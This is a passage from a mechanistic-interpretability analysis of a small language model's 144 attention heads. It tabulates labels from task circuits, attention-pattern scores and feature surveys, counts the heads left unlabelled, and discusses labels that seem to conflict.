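| L3H2 | – | previous-token 0.408, identity 0.197 | subjects of words such as "so" and "how" |
| L3H6 | – | previous-token 0.330, identity 0.192 | government bodies, extremes |
| L3H7 | – | previous-token 0.533 | – |
| L3H8 | – | previous-token 0.344 | – |
| L3H11 | – | – | order, completeness or extremes |

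The labels for L0H5 are unusually consistent. It has the highest duplicate-token score on random text, Balogh found that it responds to repeated words in ordinary sentences, and nine of its ten features in the survey concern repeated tokens. But it has no known role in any task that has been studied, so it ranks below L0H10 in the count, even though L0H10's attention is much less regular.

Four heads in layers 2 and 3 (L2H5, L2H9, L3H2 and L3H6) have both a previous-token label and a feature label about phrases. The two labels may describe the same behavior, because a head that copies information from the previous token would produce features for whatever follows a word like "under" or the name of a government body. But the heads put only 33% to 41% of their attention on the previous token, so they could also do something else.

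Two of the five position heads, L1H8 and L2H7, appear in the survey as heads that track context. A feature that becomes stronger or weaker as a text goes on could easily look like one for long-range context, especially to someone reading short passages. According to the survey, the features for L1H8 are also only weakly attributed to the head. Nobody has checked whether these features respond to position or to the subject of the text.

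### Layers 4 to 7

| Head | Task role | Pattern label | Feature label |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | series: links members that are in order | – | – |
| L4H5 | – | – | what is typical or extreme |
| L4H7 | – | identity 0.358 | repeated tokens, weakly |
| L4H11 | IOI: previous-token; acronyms: passes information between words | previous-token 0.988 | previous token |
| L5H0 | – | induction 0.425 | – |
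| L5H1 | greater-than: carries the starting year | induction 0.936 | induction with long matches |
| L5H2 | – | – | degree or limitation |
| L5H5 | IOI: induction; greater-than: carries the starting year | induction 0.927 | induction |
| L5H6 | – | previous-token 0.422 | – |
| L5H8 | IOI: induction, fuzzy; acronyms: moves information to the last position | – | – |
| L5H9 | IOI: induction, fuzzy | – | – |
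| L5H10 | – | plausible nouns | subject of the text |
| L6H3 | – | – | active verbs after a comma |
| L6H5 | – | – | phrases about building agreement |
| L6H7 | – | – | local context, such as payment or death |
| L6H8 | – | previous-token 0.490 | phrases like "as quickly as I could" |
| L6H9 | IOI: induction; greater-than: carries the starting year | induction 0.925 | induction |
| L6H11 | – | – | endings of certain verbs and phrases |
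| L7H2 | – | induction 0.849 | non-standard induction |
| L7H3 | IOI: S-inhibition | – | – |
| L7H5 | – | – | family relationships, among others |
| L7H8 | – | – | how things are going, or an action taken |
| L7H9 | IOI: S-inhibition | – | reasoning and justification |
| L7H10 | greater-than: carries the starting year | induction 0.914 | induction |
| L7H11 | series: carries information to the last position | – | – |

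The five strongest induction heads are the best-supported group in the model. All five score high on random text and have induction features in the survey, and four also have a role in a task. The evidence is much weaker for L5H8 and L5H9, the two fuzzy induction heads in the IOI circuit, which both score below 0.367 on random text.

### Layers 8 to 11

| Head | Task role | Pattern label | Feature label |
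|---|---|---|---|
| L8H1 | – | – | copies prepositions |
| L8H3 | – | – | lists and parallel phrases |
| L8H5 | – | – | constructions such as "either A or B" |
| L8H6 | IOI: S-inhibition | – | – |
| L8H8 | greater-than: carries the starting year | – | comparisons of quantity or time |
| L8H10 | IOI: S-inhibition | – | – |
| L8H11 | acronyms: letter mover; greater-than: carries the starting year | – | – |
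| L9H0 | IOI: backup name mover | – | specific concepts, such as time or eyes |
| L9H1 | greater-than: carries the starting year; weekdays and series: next item | – | succession |
| L9H2 | – | – | phrases about death, diagnosis or safety |
| L9H6 | IOI: name mover | induction 0.437 | names |
| L9H7 | IOI: backup name mover | – | – |
| L9H8 | – | – | subject of the document |
| L9H9 | IOI: name mover; acronyms: letter mover | induction 0.458 | copying, usually names |
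| L9H10 | – | – | joining phrases, such as "from X to" |
| L10H0 | IOI: name mover | – | – |
| L10H1 | IOI: backup name mover | induction 0.474 | physical or spatial properties |
| L10H2 | IOI: backup name mover; also digits and web addresses | – | digits, web addresses |
| L10H3 | weekdays: copies the day | – | – |
| L10H4 | – | – | separators in times and phone numbers |
| L10H5 | – | – | tense and hypothetical statements |
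| L10H6 | IOI: backup name mover | – | official titles |
| L10H7 | IOI: negative name mover; general account: copy suppression | induction 0.367 | suppression |
| L10H10 | IOI: backup name mover; acronyms: letter mover | – | completes capital letters |
| L10H11 | – | – | certain relationships between concepts |
| L11H2 | IOI: backup name mover | – | – |
| L11H3 | – | – | long-range context |
| L11H4 | acronyms: letter mover | – | copies a single letter |
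| L11H9 | IOI: backup name mover | – | – |
| L11H10 | IOI: negative name mover | – | – |

The survey associates L8H8 with comparisons of quantity or time, which fits the greater-than task, where the model must compare years. However, Hanna and colleagues found that the comparison takes place mostly in the MLPs.

L10H6 copies names in the IOI task when the usual name movers are missing, and its features concern official titles. One behavior might explain both labels, since a title such as "Senator" usually comes just before a name. The weights give some support for this. Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for the tokens whose unembedding vectors lie closest to the directions each head writes to, and many of the top tokens for L10H6 relate to politics. The same method links L9H4 to personal pronouns and L8H5 to punctuation such as "?" and "!".

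These token lists do not count as labels here. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked which tokens the heads made more likely on ordinary web text and found no meaningful pattern. They suggested that most passages have nothing to do with a head's top tokens, so averaging may hide the head's effect.

### The count

The three task circuits have 26, 8 and 7 heads. Eight heads appear in two circuits each, so there are 33 distinct heads (26 + 8 + 7 − 8). The studies of series and weekdays add L1H5, L4H4, L7H11 and L10H3, for a total of 37. One of the 37, L10H7, has a general account and is counted at that higher level, which leaves 36 heads at the level of a task role.

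A further 22 heads have a pattern label but no task role:

- 8 previous-token heads
- 4 identity heads (L0H3, L0H4, L1H11 and L4H7)
- 2 induction heads (L5H0 and L7H2)
- 1 duplicate-token head (L0H5)
- 5 position heads
- 2 heads that favor plausible nouns

The survey's table of notable heads lists 43, of which 24 are already counted under a higher standard. The other 19, plus L0H8 and three heads described by Adler and colleagues, make 23 heads with only a feature label. That leaves 144 − (1 + 36 + 22 + 23) = 62 heads with no specific label.

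The next table shows how the totals change under other rules.

| Rule | General account | Task role | Pattern label | Feature label only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 36 | 22 | 23 | 62 |
| Induction score above 0.8 | 1 | 36 | 21 | 23 | 63 |
| 16 induction heads | 1 | 36 | 22–28 | 17–23 | 56–62 |
| All attention scores above 0.5 | 1 | 36 | 13 | 29 | 65 |
| No credit for backup name movers | 1 | 30 | 23 | 25 | 65 |

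The number of induction heads ranges from 5 to 16 depending on the cutoff, but the choice hardly affects the total. Eight of the ten heads with the highest induction scores already count at a higher standard, so the strictest cutoff removes only L5H0. Balogh counted 16 induction heads without listing them. If the 16 include those ten, they add at most six heads to the pattern labels, and some or all of the six may already have another label.

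With a cutoff of 0.5 for every attention score, nine heads lose their pattern label. Six of them still have a feature label, and the other three, L3H8, L5H0 and L5H6, have no label.

The last row excludes backup roles, which appear mainly after researchers ablate other heads. L10H2 and L10H10 still have a task role because of other tasks, but L9H7, L11H2 and L11H9 have no other label. This rule is reasonable for describing the intact model, but backup heads also matter for predicting the effects of an ablation.

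### Labels that seem to conflict

| Head | First label | Second label | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H7 | identity | duplicate-token | compatible: one concerns attention, the other output |
| L3H0 | duplicate-token | attends to the whole prefix | contradictory when a token repeats |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | reasoning and justification | different inputs |
| L1H5 and L9H1 | succession in L1H5 | succession in L9H1 | different steps |

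**L4H7.** The survey described L4H7 as a weak or non-standard duplicate-token head. The attention tests count against that description if it means that the head attends to earlier copies of a token. On random text, its duplicate-token score is not among the ten highest, the lowest of which is only 0.023. It is also not one of the four heads that Balogh found selective for repeated words in ordinary sentences.

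The feature label could still be right about what L4H7 writes. L0H1, L0H5 and L3H0 are in earlier layers and may already have marked the current token as a repeat. An identity head that attends to its own position could read that mark and pass it on, which would make its features active on repeated tokens. If so, ablating the three earlier heads should make those features much less active. If the features stayed active, L4H7 would have to be getting the information elsewhere, perhaps from other positions, which receive nearly two-thirds of its attention.

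**L3H0.** These two labels do contradict each other, because both describe where the head attends when a token repeats. Balogh's own test is evidence against the whole-prefix label. It replaced the repeated word with increasingly different words, and L3H0's attention to the first word fell to 53% of its usual level for the closest replacements and to almost nothing at a cosine similarity of 0.4. A head that attended to the whole prefix would not have responded to the change.

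Balogh suggested that L3H0 combines broad attention with some sensitivity to the token. That is plausible for text without repeated tokens, where the head must still distribute its attention. When a token repeats, the evidence clearly favors calling it a duplicate-token head.

**L7H9.** The two labels come from different kinds of text, so the head could easily do both. A single description might also cover part of the overlap, since "of which", "to which" and "for which" all refer back to something mentioned earlier, and an S-inhibition head helps determine which earlier name the model should use. But "because" and "in fact" do not fit, so the description is at best incomplete.

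The survey's table omits the other three S-inhibition heads, L7H3, L8H6 and L8H10. The survey therefore provides independent support for the IOI role of the induction heads but not of the S-inhibition heads. Researchers could look for such support by taking the signal that L7H9 writes in IOI sentences and searching ordinary text for places where it writes the same signal.

**L1H5 and L9H1.** Kissane and colleagues assign succession to both heads. Their table gives the label to L1H5 and omits L9H1, but elsewhere they attribute layer 9's succession features to L9H1. The two heads appear to handle different steps. L1H5 links the members of a series, which could help the model recognize the series. L9H1 supplies the next item, so it is the better candidate for the name "successor head". Nobody has shown that L9H1 depends on L1H5's output.

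### Where the unexplained heads are

| Layer | Task role or general account | Pattern label | Feature label only | None | Heads with no specific label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | L0H0, L0H2, L0H6, L0H7, L0H11 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | L1H1, L1H4, L1H7, L1H9 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | L2H1, L2H4, L2H6, L2H8, L2H10, L2H11 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | L3H1, L3H3, L3H4, L3H5, L3H9, L3H10 |
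| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | L4H0, L4H1, L4H2, L4H3, L4H6, L4H8, L4H9, L4H10 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | L5H3, L5H4, L5H7, L5H11 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | L6H0, L6H1, L6H2, L6H4, L6H6, L6H10 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | L7H0, L7H1, L7H4, L7H6, L7H7 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | L8H0, L8H2, L8H4, L8H7, L8H9 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | L9H3, L9H4, L9H5, L9H11 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 2 | L10H8, L10H9 |
| 11 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 7 | L11H0, L11H1, L11H5, L11H6, L11H7, L11H8, L11H11 |
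| Total | 37 | 22 | 23 | 62 | |

The 62 heads without a label are spread fairly evenly through the model, with 21 in layers 0 to 3, 23 in layers 4 to 7 and 18 in layers 8 to 11. Layer 4 has the most unlabelled heads and layer 10 the fewest. The strength of the evidence varies much more, as only 6 of the 48 heads in the first four layers have a task role, compared with 11 in the middle four and 20 in the last four.

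This difference probably comes more from how researchers searched than from the heads themselves. Fifteen of the 20 late heads are in the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues traced backward from the output. An early head that affects the prediction only through many later components is harder to find this way.

In the table, 10 of the 24 heads in layers 5 and 6 are unlabelled, which is close to the average. But Kissane and colleagues found these layers hard to interpret apart from induction, and the labels in layer 5 reflect this. Five of its eight labelled heads have induction labels, and the survey's table names only two heads there, both induction heads. Of the other three labelled heads, L5H6 has a moderate previous-token score, L5H2 has been tentatively described in terms of degree or limitation, and L5H10 has features about many subjects that might or might not amount to one role.

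The survey names four heads in layer 6 besides L6H9, which is more than in most layers. Their labels are narrow. For example, L6H5 is labeled as dealing with phrases about building agreement, which gives little idea of what it does on most text. No experiment has tested any of the four.

A head without a label may still do something, and its features may still make sense. The survey's layer summaries include features for active verbs such as "do" and "share" in layer 4 and features that complete web addresses in layer 8, but the table does not link either group to a head. Some unlabelled heads in those layers may well produce these features.

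Several unlabelled heads also have strong connections to the rest of the model. Yamagiwa and colleagues matched heads by the overlap of their weights and found that L7H6 had the highest total of any head for links from its output to the queries of later heads. L7H7 had the second-highest total for links from earlier heads to its keys. The weights show only that these two heads could exchange information with many others, but that makes them good candidates for the next detailed study.
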